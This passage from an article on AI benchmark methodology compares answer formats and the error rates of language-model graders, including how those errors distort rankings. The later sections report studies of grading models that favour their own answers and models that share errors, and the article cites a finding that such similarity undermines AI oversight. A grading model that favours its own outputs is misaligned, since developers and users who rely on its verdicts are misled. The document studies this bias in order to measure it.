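But the writing assessment differed from multiple choice in much more than the need to produce an answer. All four marks came from a single piece on a set topic, so an unfamiliar topic or a strict grader would lower all of them. In the best-fitting model, language skills accounted for 69 percent of the variance in the multiple-choice scores and 14 percent in the writing scores. About half the variance in the writing scores was random error or specific to one of the four marks. Stevens and Clauser doubt that the writing scores measured a separate language ability, since the four marks had so little in common. The study is good evidence that an essay and a multiple-choice test are not interchangeable, but it provides little evidence about answers of one word or number.

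The rest of the dissenting evidence is mixed. Goecke and colleagues mention one study in which multiple-choice scores explained only half the variance in essay-like answers, and another that found no relationship between the formats. Half the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.71. If both tests had a reliability of 0.80, the correlation corrected for measurement error would be 0.88, which is too low for equivalence but much higher than "half the variance" suggests. Contrary to Traub and Fisher, other studies found that a single factor described both formats on verbal tasks.

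The difference between boys' and girls' scores also depends on the format. *Gender Bias in Test Item Formats* (Shear, 2023) compared boys' and girls' answers in 35 countries on PISA, an international test of high-school-age students, in 2009, 2012 and 2015. After adjustment for overall differences in mathematics and reading, boys did relatively better on multiple choice and girls on constructed response, though the study's design can't show why. The gap was larger in reading. In the United States, replacing an all-multiple-choice test with an all-constructed-response one could lower boys' scores relative to girls' by 0.08 to 0.11 standard deviations.

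A difference of this size barely lowers a correlation. If the formats were otherwise perfectly equivalent, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups of equal size would lower their correlation from 1 to about 0.999, but it would still matter to anyone comparing the groups. Families of language models could differ in the same way. If the answer options helped one developer's models slightly more than another's, the correlation over all models would barely change, but which developer's models scored higher could depend on the format.

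### Fifty-three models on 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to language models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and sorted the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or refusal (declining harmful requests). They checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models alike. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model hardly beat the median one, and four more on which many answers failed because of their formatting.

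To compare the effects of concept and format, they took the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. For every pair of benchmarks, they predicted the correlation between the model rankings from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a score format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers graded by exact match, and free answers graded by a model. Shared format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for shared concept.

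The clear divide, however, was between benchmarks graded by a model and all the others. When Desai and colleagues divided the formats into only these two groups, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058. Multiple-choice and exact-match benchmarks did not separate cleanly, so the study gives little support to the idea that producing an answer takes a different ability from selecting one.

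The benchmarks listed in the paper's appendix overlap in a way that makes it hard to establish that grading by a model changes what a benchmark measures.

| Concept | Graded by a model | Graded by fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 9 | 1 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 8 |
| Comprehension | 0 | 2 |

All the model-graded benchmarks are about refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks are graded by a model. In 155 of the 190 possible pairs of the 20 benchmarks, the two benchmarks share either both concept and type of grading or neither, so these pairs can't be used to separate the effect of concept from that of grading. Of the 35 informative pairs, 16 pair a reasoning benchmark with a comprehension one. Desai and colleagues found elsewhere in the study that benchmarks for different capabilities (apart from summarization) ranked models about as similarly as benchmarks for the same capability.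 If reasoning and comprehension are hardly distinct, treating them as two concepts makes concept look like a poor predictor.

The other 19 pairs all involve the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, a safety benchmark. Its ranking of models was closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of the other refusal benchmarks. However, it asks a model to choose between two options, whereas the other refusal benchmarks check whether the model turns down a harmful request. A model could choose well and still comply with the request. Its ranking correlated at about 0.5 with those of two reasoning benchmarks, but Desai and colleagues predicted individual answers noticeably better by assuming that it and each reasoning benchmark measure separate abilities than by assuming a shared one.

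The study also shows that benchmarks with the same type of grader don't necessarily rank models alike. Over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model wrongly declines harmless requests, use a model as grader, as the refusal benchmarks do. Yet the two sets of rankings had an average correlation of −0.42, since models that refuse more readily tend to do well on refusal benchmarks and badly on over-refusal ones. Desai and colleagues left over-refusal out of the format comparison, and including it would probably have weakened the apparent effect of format. Graders may still add a pattern of their own, for reasons covered in a later section.

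The design limits the comparison in two other ways. Answers were limited to 5 tokens (words or pieces of words) for multiple choice, 10 for short free answers and 200 for refusal tasks, so length varied along with format and content. The four benchmarks with formatting failures also all used exact match. The instructions for one of them, bAbI, required a single-word answer, although 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 models got all 52 wrong. Excluding such benchmarks was sensible, but it removed cases in which exact-match rankings differed most from the rest.

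Desai and colleagues checked that their result held for models released before and after October 2024, and that it held when they changed the grader on four benchmarks. Neither check separates the effect of refusal from that of grading by a model, because both keep the same benchmarks. A better test would put the same reasoning questions, and the same questions about harmful requests, into all three formats. Their closest approach to this crossed design used tests of gender and racial bias, where scores for different groups on the same benchmark correlated far more strongly than scores for the same group on different benchmarks. The average correlations differed by 0.72. Benchmark design can evidently matter a great deal, but here it included the task and the scoring rule as well as the response format.

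### What a high correlation leaves open at the top

The 53 models ranged from 0.5 billion to at least 685 billion parameters. Almost any two tests of ability will rank models that differ this much in a similar order. People choosing among the best models compare a much narrower group, for which the same two tests can give far less similar rankings.

Let r be the correlation between multiple-choice and constructed-response scores over all models, and let both scores have a standard deviation of 1. Multiple choice then predicts a share r² of the variance in constructed responses and leaves 1 − r² unexplained. Now take a group whose multiple-choice scores have a standard deviation of only u. The predictable variance shrinks to r²u², but the unexplained variance stays the same. The correlation within the group is therefore

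r(group) = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r is 0.95 and the group has one fifth of the full standard deviation, this gives 0.19 / √(0.0975 + 0.0361), or about 0.52.

| Correlation over all models | Half the full spread | One fifth | One tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

To see what a correlation of 0.52 means for the ranking of models, suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points in both formats over all models, and 4 points among the best models on multiple choice. If one of these best models leads another by 4 points on multiple choice, its expected lead on constructed responses is 3.8 points. But each model's constructed-response score varies around its predicted value with a standard deviation of 6.2 points, so the difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 8.8 points. If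 this variation is normally distributed, the model with the higher multiple-choice score has about a one-in-three chance of scoring lower on constructed responses.

The formula assumes that the relation between the two scores is a straight line, that the same line holds for the best models, and that the scatter around it is equally wide at every level. It also assumes that the group was selected by its multiple-choice scores. If it was selected by another leaderboard, the calculation also requires the correlations with that leaderboard.

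The straight line is probably wrong near a ceiling. In the earlier example of two strong models, raising ability from 3.0 to 3.5 added 4.3 points to the constructed-response score but only 1.4 to the easier multiple-choice score. In the middle of the scale, raising ability from 0 to 0.5 adds about 11 points to the constructed-response score and 9 to the multiple-choice score. A small multiple-choice lead near the top can therefore correspond to a larger constructed-response lead than the line predicts, and the formula then overstates the disagreement between the formats. If the scatter is wider among the best models, the formula understates it.

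The meaning of the 0.95 also depends on whether it is an observed correlation or one corrected for measurement error. Two equivalent tests with reliabilities of 0.95 have an observed correlation of 0.95, and all their disagreement is random. If the standard deviation were 20 points, each score would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, more than the whole spread of the top group. Longer tests would remove most of this disagreement. A corrected correlation of 0.95 means that the formats would order some models differently even on tests of unlimited length.

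Random choice of questions explains little of the disagreement between the formats on very large benchmarks. A model that gets 90 percent right on 5,000 questions has a standard error of only about 0.4 percentage points. If two formats correlate at 0.95 on a benchmark of that size, most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation must come from a real difference in what they measure, a curved relation between the scores, or errors in grading the free answers.

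## Grading errors and what they do to differences between models

Developers increasingly use language models to grade free answers, and every grading error changes a score. Some of these models, called matchers, compare each response with a reference answer, while others, called judges, grade from the question and response alone.

### What a matcher does

In their prompt for matchers, Chandak and colleagues instruct the model to judge only whether the response matches the reference, not whether it is correct. To match, a response must contain at least as much information as the reference, in any wording, so "Labrador" matches a reference of "dog" but not the reverse. Numbers must agree to within 1 percent.

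Other evaluators set different rules. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for graders that use reference answers, prompts the matcher to treat units as an irrelevant detail. A response that leaves out the unit can then still match, but "5 kilometres" would also match a reference of "5 metres".

Vague answers cause disagreement even when the rules cover them. *Judging the Judges* (2024) told human graders to reject "December" if the reference is "December 20", and to accept "December 20, in Paris" unless the extra detail is wrong. Grading models can be stricter than people about vague answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), people accepted 72.0 percent of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, while a grading model accepted 62.1 percent. In nearly all the disagreements, only the people accepted the answer, and some of these answers were consistent with the facts but lacked detail.

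Matching can also go wrong when a question has several right answers and the reference contains only one. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) gives the example "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The reference answer was for who plays the girl in the 2003 film, but the model interpreted the question as asking for the characters' names. The matcher, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted the model's answer. The researchers checked 30 of the matcher's verdicts and counted only this one as an error, though the model's answer is arguably correct.

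A response can also name several candidates, which raises the chance that one will match. The prompt by Chandak and colleagues allows additional correct answers, and they did not test whether models could exploit this. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) has a stricter rule for questions with several right answers. Every item in the response must be in the reference set, though the response need not list the whole set.

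If the reference is wrong, a matcher that follows its instructions will reject the true answer and accept the false one, but matchers don't always follow their instructions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with false ones and told 13 models to grade against them. On science questions with a randomly chosen false reference, GPT-4o graded according to the reference only 49.8 percent of the time, compared with 98.5 percent for the original references. This rose to 77.1 percent when the false reference was plausible, as a mistaken key usually is. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6 percent with the original references to 95.3 percent with random ones.

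The most common failure was rejecting a response that matched the false reference. The rejection may be correct, but the resulting score mixes two grading methods, and readers can't tell which responses the grading model compared with the reference and which it judged independently.

### What a judge does

Chandak and colleagues prompt a model to judge whether a response is correct to the best of its knowledge, and add that the response should answer the question fully and not be vague. The judge sees no reference answer, so a bad reference can't mislead it, and it can accept any of several right answers. But it has to recall or work out the answer, including the right unit, so it is likely to fail on questions that are also hard for the model being tested. It also has no reference to show how specific the answer should be.

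*Do Before You Judge* (2025) tests a compromise in which the judge first answers the question and then uses its own answer as the reference. Judges became much better at catching wrong responses to questions they had answered correctly. They graded worse on questions they had answered incorrectly, because they compared correct responses with a wrong reference.

### How errors shrink a gap

Sensitivity (Se) is the share of right answers that a grader accepts, and specificity (Sp) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a model's true accuracy is q, its observed score should be

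observed = Se·q + (1 − Sp)(1 − q) = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)q

The first form adds the right answers the grader accepts to the wrong ones it accepts. The second shows that a true difference of one point between two models becomes an observed difference of only Se + Sp − 1 points. Observed scores can range from 1 − Sp to Se.

A grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 multiplies gaps by 0.80 and squeezes all scores into the range from 15 to 95 percent. Two models with true accuracies of 90 and 80 percent would score 87 and 79. Blind guessing multiplies gaps by 0.75 with four options and 0.90 with ten, so a mediocre grader can compress a gap more than a ten-option test does. (Guessing is a special case of the same formula, in which the grader accepts every right answer and a share 1/m of the wrong ones.)

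Accepting wrong answers mostly helps weak models, because they give more of them, and rejecting right answers mostly hurts strong models. This grader raises scores below 75 percent and lowers scores above that.

Near the top of the scale, the factor of 0.80 understates the effect of grading errors. The share of information that remains after grading is (Se + Sp − 1)²q(1 − q) divided by observed(1 − observed). As with guessing, this formula applies when two similar models are compared on separate random samples of questions, and it assumes that grading errors are random.

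| True accuracy | Observed score | Information kept by this grader | Information kept under four-option guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 87% | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 98% | 93.4% | 0.20 | 0.75 |

A model with a true accuracy of 98 percent makes two real mistakes per hundred questions, and the grader wrongly rejects about five of its correct answers. Most of the marks it loses are therefore grading errors. These false rejections reduce precision most near the ceiling, where guessing reduces it least. They also make a benchmark look less saturated than it is, because a perfect model would score only 95 percent.

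### The agreement study by Chandak and colleagues

Chandak and colleagues measured how well several methods agree with trusted grading. They used Scott's pi, which corrects agreement for chance:

pi = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if both accepted answers at random, at the average of their acceptance rates. Correcting for it is necessary because, if a model is right 70 percent of the time, a grader that accepts every answer would agree with the truth 70 percent of the time, though its pi would be about −0.18.

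They began with the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems for which rule-based software can check whether two expressions are equal. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the problems and used the software's grades as the ground truth.

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without a reference | 0.72 |
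| Multiple choice, options shown one at a time | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple-choice cloze | 0.07 |

A tiny model with a reference thus graded much better than DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, did without one. When the graded model is right about half the time, as it was here, a grader's pi is roughly equal to Se + Sp − 1. If DeepSeek V3 made errors at the same rates on other models' answers, grading without a reference would shrink the differences between models to about 72 percent of their true size, a slightly greater reduction than blind guessing among four options causes.

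People graded the answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond because no software can. For MMLU-Pro, Chandak and colleagues used a model to remove questions that can't be answered without their options, drew 800 of the rest, balanced across subjects, and gave 200 to each of GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. For GPQA-Diamond, all four models answered all 198 questions. Two of the researchers independently compared the responses with the reference answers, using web search and calculators. They spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro response and five minutes on each GPQA-Diamond question with its four responses. They then kept only clear questions with a single right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

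On both benchmarks, the better matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even small Qwen3 models came close. Judges without reference answers agreed less well with the human graders. More than 80 percent of the errors that DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made as judges came from accepting wrong answers. Chandak and colleagues think judges often accept an answer that looks right without working through the problem.

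### What the agreement figures compare

The figure of 0.26 for multiple choice comes from comparing the option that Qwen2.5-7B selected with the answer it wrote when it had no options, so it reflects the change of task as well as any measurement error. It does not measure grading errors, because a program that checks a letter against the key makes none. In 85 percent of the disagreements, the model got credit on multiple choice for a problem it failed without options. Recognition, elimination and luck can all produce this result.

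Even a harmless difference between the formats lowers pi. Blind guessing, for example, leaves the expected order of models unchanged, but a model that knows 52 percent of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest would have a pi of about 0.75.

The comparison also favours the matchers because they graded the same text as the rule-based software, whereas the multiple-choice result came from a new attempt at the problem. A model with a 70 percent chance of solving a problem will solve it in only one of two attempts 42 percent of the time, even if the format stays the same. The fair baseline for 0.26 would be the agreement between two sets of free answers from the same model.

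The human-graded samples are a better test of the graders, but the filter removed most of the cases with vague or alternative answers, which are the hardest for matching. The human graders also worked from the same references as the matchers, because few people could check graduate-level science in a minute. If a reference was wrong, the humans and the matchers would have made the same mistake and counted as agreeing, and a judge's acceptance of the true answer would have counted as a false acceptance.

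Agreement among several matchers has the same weakness. Suzgun and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro grade 850 free answers about the news against shared references, and all three gave the same grade on 94.7 percent. This shows that they applied the references consistently, but they could agree just as easily when a reference was out of date.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how much grading error a shared reference can hide by having annotators look up the facts without seeing the references. About 30 percent of the answers that reference-based labels marked wrong were actually right, while only about 4 percent of those marked right were wrong. Measured against the facts, a matcher based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rejected 20 percent of right answers and accepted 3 percent of wrong ones, which shrinks differences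 between models to about 0.78 of their true size. An exact-match program rejected 82 percent of right answers, which shrinks the differences to 0.17 of their true size.

The researchers improved the result by letting the grader consult evidence from Wikipedia when an answer did not match the reference. The grader then rejected only 8 percent of right answers but accepted 7 percent of wrong ones, and the factor rose to 0.85. The questions came from trivia and web searches, and the reference answers to such questions are often incomplete or outdated. The problem is probably smaller on questions that people have checked to make sure they have a single right answer.

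### Error rates of recent graders

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, wrote 755 questions about solar cells, such as what the median result was for a group of devices. To avoid doubtful reference answers, they calculated the answers from 45,441 device records. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B gave 4,530 answers, of which 20.4 percent were right. Three models then graded these answers with and without the reference answers.

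| Grader | Reference | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Gap multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 97.7% | 99.9% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 69.3% | 88.9% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 83.4% | 89.7% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 58.9% | 54.3% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 92.7% | 83.0% | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 77.6% | 42.0% | 0.20 |

These questions are about as hard to grade as possible, since nobody can work out such a median without the records. Giving Claude Opus 5.5 the passages that the systems had retrieved hardly helped. With them, it rejected a third of the right answers and accepted 9 percent of the wrong ones. These errors nearly cancelled, and the overall score of 20.8 percent was almost exactly right, so an accurate average is poor evidence that individual answers were graded accurately.

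The share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances depends partly on how many of the answers were wrong. In the same data, Claude Opus 5.5 without references was much more likely to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one, but about 58 percent of its errors were false acceptances because four fifths of the answers were wrong. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60 to 65 percent of the errors made by its three best small judges were false acceptances. We can't work out a judge's specificity from this figure, or from the 80 percent in the study by Chandak and colleagues, without also knowing how many answers were wrong.

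On more ordinary questions, recent graders often agree closely with people. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, every grading model tested agreed with human verdicts on more than 96 percent of 150 answers. With so few answers, 97 percent agreement has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the sample can't show which grader is best. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with people on 90 to 93 percent of answers from four leading models. It scored each model 1 to 2 points higher than people did, ranked the models in the same order, and put the best 9.7 points ahead of the worst, compared with 9.3 in the human grading.

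Agreement can also be high because the answers are easy to grade. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a grader reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.919 with a reference and 0.645 with neither a reference nor background material. But the right answers in that test repeated the reference, which made them easy to accept. Right answers that paraphrased the reference or used unusual notation would be harder to grade.

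### Correcting a score with human grades

An evaluator who knows a grader's error rates can solve the formula for true accuracy:

corrected score = (observed + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In practice the evaluator has to estimate Se and Sp from a sample of answers that people have also graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the result as

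[observed(1 − observed)/n + (1 − q)²Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + q²Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where q is the corrected score, n is the number of answers that only the model graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the human-graded sample.

Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time and the grader has the error rates from the earlier example. On 1,000 questions the model should score 87 percent, with a standard error of 1.1 points. People then grade another 200 of its answers and find 180 right and 20 wrong. Correcting the score removes the 3-point bias but raises the standard error to 2.5 points. More test questions would not reduce the standard error below about 2.1, because the human-graded sample is still small. The evaluator could also ignore the grading model and report the share of those 200 answers that people accepted, which also has a standard error of 2.1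 points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate when the corrected score is better than the human grades alone. For a model that is right about half the time, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 0.85, even with unlimited test questions. By their formula, a model that is right 90 percent of the time needs a grader with values of about 0.93.

Reusing one human-graded sample for many models greatly reduces the human grading needed for the correction. The corrected gap between two models is then the observed gap divided by Se + Sp − 1. Like the correction for guessing, this restores the size of the gaps between models on average, but it can't change their order or make an inconclusive lead conclusive.

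Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how much a poor judge can distort a comparison between models. Mistral Large read the reasoning two models had written for MMLU-Pro questions, with the final letter removed, and judged without an answer key whether it led to the right answer. On law questions, it accepted about 85 percent of right answers but rejected only about 30 percent of wrong ones, so the measured gap in accuracy between models should be about a sixth of the true gap.

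One model was 2.6 points better than the other. The raw scores differed by 2.5 points, close to the true gap only because the judge happened to overrate both models by nearly the same amount. After correction, the gap was 12.6 points, with a 95 percent interval from −7.1 to 37.4. Another method, PPI++, starts from human grades of each model's own answers and uses the judge only to reduce random error. It gave a gap of 1.1 points, with an interval from −7.7 to 10.3, but it needs new human grades for every model.

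Reusing a sample also requires the grader to have the same error rates for every model. If it does, and Se + Sp is greater than 1, grading errors can't change the expected order. But when Qwen3-14B graded the solar-cell answers without references, the system it ranked first was the least accurate of the six, right only 4.2 percent of the time. The grader's error rates must therefore have differed between systems.

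## Findings about human tests that fail when a model grades a model

Exam boards have long had safeguards against graders whose errors differ from one test taker to the next. They can also usually rely on other conditions, such as examiners knowing more than the candidates and new candidates writing much like earlier ones. Developers who apply findings from human tests to language models often can't rely on these conditions.

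### How exam boards handle severe graders

Some human graders are harsher than others. Exam boards reduce the effect of this by spreading each candidate's answers over several graders and having more than one person grade some of them. In the experiment at the National Board of Medical Examiners, four people graded each short answer independently, and three physicians settled their disagreements. Mee and colleagues report that any two of the four graders agreed on about 98 percent of responses.

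If the graders' work overlaps, statisticians can also estimate how severe each one is and adjust the scores. They use the many-facet Rasch model, which adds the grader to the logistic curve. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) gives a version for marks from 1 to 5:

log(chance of mark c + 1 / chance of mark c) = quality − severity − criterion − threshold

The quality term measures how good the answer is, and the severity term measures how harshly the grader marks. The criterion term accounts for high marks being harder to get for, say, accuracy than for style, and the threshold is the difficulty of moving up from mark c. If one grader is equally likely to give an answer a 3 or a 4, a grader who is one unit more severe will choose the 4 over the 3 27 percent of the time.

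Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied this method to 12 language models that graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for a Brazilian school exam. The most lenient and most severe models were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, although all 12 had similar correlations with human marks (0.47 to 0.56). On four sets of English essays, the gap was 15 to 33 percent of the scale, compared with about 1 percent between two trained people.

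Severity does little harm to a leaderboard on which one grader marks every model, because it moves all the scores in the same direction. But it rules out comparing scores from two leaderboards with different graders. The severity term is a single number for each grader, so it can't correct for a grader that is lenient towards some test takers and strict with others. Sunkavalli's graders marked essays by students, so the study could not show whether they would favour their own work.

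### How a biased grader reverses an order

Suppose a grader accepts 97 percent of right answers from both model A and model B, but rejects a larger share of A's wrong answers than of B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| Right answers accepted | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 95% | 80% |
| Observed score | 78.6% | 80.1% |

The grader accepts some wrong answers, which adds 1 point to A's score and 4.4 points to B's, enough to put B ahead. More questions would only make this wrong order look more certain. Readers could not detect the problem from the grader's overall accuracy, which is about 95 percent. Even if the grader rejected 86 percent of B's wrong answers, B would still score slightly higher than A.

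Strong models give few wrong answers, so near the ceiling the grader's errors on right answers matter more. If A and B have true accuracies of 96 and 95 percent, the same difference in rejected wrong answers no longer reverses their ranking. But the ranking does reverse if the grader rejects 95 percent of wrong answers from both models and accepts 97 percent of A's right answers and 99 percent of B's. A then scores 93.3 and B scores 94.3.

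A medical test that makes more errors in one group than in another distorts any comparison of the two, a problem epidemiologists have studied since the 1950s. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found signs of the same problem in an automatic scorer used to compare prompts rather than models. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that did not exist, and the scorer flagged unsupported claims. It agreed with a reference grader on 92.4 percent of 288 responses, but it wrongly flagged between 2.6 and 33.3 percent of acceptable responses, depending on the prompt.

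Those rates are rough because they come from only 48 responses per prompt, and a statistical test could not rule out that they were all equal. A second sample, with 300 matched responses per prompt, gives firmer evidence. The scorer's results for two prompts differed by 9.3 points, while the reference grader's differed by 2.3. The reference grader was also a language model, so the study shows that two automatic graders disagreed, but not which was right.

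### Graders that favour their own answers

Testing for self-preference without relying on another grader's opinion requires tasks that a program can check. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used two such benchmarks, one with instructions like "no commas" and one with programming problems. Twelve models graded their own work and one another's. The researchers divided the rate at which each model passed its own work that had failed the program's check by the rate at which it passed such work from unrelated models.

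This ratio was above 1 for 11 of the 12 graders on the instructions, but clearly above 1 for only two. Most graders favoured their own code on the programming problems, and GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as that of unrelated models. A model that misses a mistake when writing code may well miss it again when grading.

We can't tell much about scores from a ratio unless we also know how often the grader passes failed work in general. If a grader accepts 5 percent of other models' wrong answers and 7.5 percent of its own, the ratio is 1.5, and a model with 80 percent accuracy gains half a point by grading itself. If the rates are 20 and 30 percent, the ratio is the same but the model gains two points. GPT-5 was right in 97 percent of its verdicts on code, so its ratio of 20 probably affects scores much less than a reader would expect from its size.

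Self-preference had larger effects on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, where it changed scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points. The true grades were unknown, so Pombal and colleagues compared each grader with the majority vote of five models. Two Llama models graded their own answers more strictly than other models' answers, so the bias doesn't always favour the grader.

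In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without being told which model had written which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did, and all eight models showed this bias. Naming the model that wrote each answer reduced the gap slightly, by 0.09 places.

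Comparing how different graders rank the same answer prevents a model from appearing biased just because it writes better answers. But a model that is right about a disputed treatment will also rank its own answer higher than mistaken graders do. Such cases are unlikely to explain why all eight models favoured themselves. The graders had no reference answers and judged qualities such as clinical usefulness as well as accuracy, so the size of the effect may be different for questions with one short answer.

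A model that grades its own work leniently is not necessarily favouring it. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own first submissions 54 percent on average, while Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same submissions 2 percent and GPT-6 Sol gave them zero. But Haiku was an erratic grader in general. It gave full marks to eight of the 21 first-round submissions it graded and zero to seven.

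### Errors that models share

The bias extends to models that resemble the grader. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement would occur even between unrelated models, because some wrong answers are more attractive than others. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company.

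A grader that shares a test taker's misconception will accept the resulting wrong answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between the scores graders gave and how similar each test taker was to the grader. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models tend to be similar to a strong grader and also deserve higher scores, but the relation remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

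Shared errors also make it less useful to rotate graders or combine them in a panel. If the errors of k graders have an average correlation of r, their combined verdict is worth about k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average error correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong together on about 5 percent of the items, which would almost never happen with independent graders.

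Choosing graders from different companies may not help much. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42 on one benchmark, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 when a leading model was paired with a weaker open one. But adding weaker graders does not always make the majority vote more accurate, because they make more mistakes. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of graders from five model families reduced self-preference without removing it.

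A grader's preferences affect every benchmark it grades, which may explain part of the clustering of model-graded benchmarks that Desai and colleagues found.

### Long answers

Some graders also prefer long answers, which would favour models that write at length. Ansari and colleagues cite a medical experiment in which long responses still got high scores after researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

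A correlation between length and score is weaker evidence of a bias toward length, because complete answers tend to be longer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), two small or mid-sized models answered 24 open questions from Taiwanese exams and graded the answers against a marking scheme. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a typical rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74. But Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's, and their average scores differed by no more than 1% of full marks. The graders apparently rewarded answers that covered more of the marking scheme, and those answers were often longer.

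### Whether a reference answer prevents favouritism

Most of the evidence for self-preference comes from graders without a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues saw no sign of it when they used DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B as matchers. The three matchers ranked the models slightly differently on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Lin's graders, which also had a marking scheme, did not noticeably favour models from their own family either. GPT-5.6 Luna scored Claude's answers 0.012 of full marks higher than its own.

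This is unsurprising, because a grader can favour a model only by making errors, and matchers make few. If a matcher accepts at most 2 percent of any model's wrong answers, a model with 80 percent accuracy can gain at most 0.4 percentage points from false acceptances. The limit is higher for graders that make more errors. For example, the matcher that rejected 20 percent of right answers to trivia and web-search questions could treat two models very differently.

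The three matchers may also have made the same errors, in which case their rankings would agree even if they were wrong. Chandak and colleagues kept only clear questions with a single right answer, which leave a grader little room for judgment. Their results support using matchers on such questions, but provide little evidence about vaguer ones.

### When the test taker knows more than the grader

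An examiner in a school or medical exam normally knows more than the candidates. The makers of a benchmark for the strongest models can't assume this, because the best available grader may be one of the models being tested, or a weaker model.

Kim and colleagues show that a grader that treats its own answers as the key overrates models weaker than itself, because it accepts the wrong answers they share, and underrates stronger models, because it rejects right answers that differ from its own. Suppose the grader is 80 percent accurate, each stronger model correctly answers every question that a weaker one does, and two models that both get a question wrong give the same answer 60 percent of the time.

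| Test taker | True accuracy | Both right | Both wrong, same answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 70% | 70% | 12% | 82% |
| The grader itself | 80% | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Stronger model | 90% | 80% | 6% | 86% |

The 20-point gap between the weaker and the stronger model shrinks to 4 points, and the grader ranks first. Developers who remove the answer options to avoid a ceiling could therefore create a new one at the grader's level of knowledge. Real judges may do better, because a judge that reads a worked solution can sometimes identify it as better than its own.

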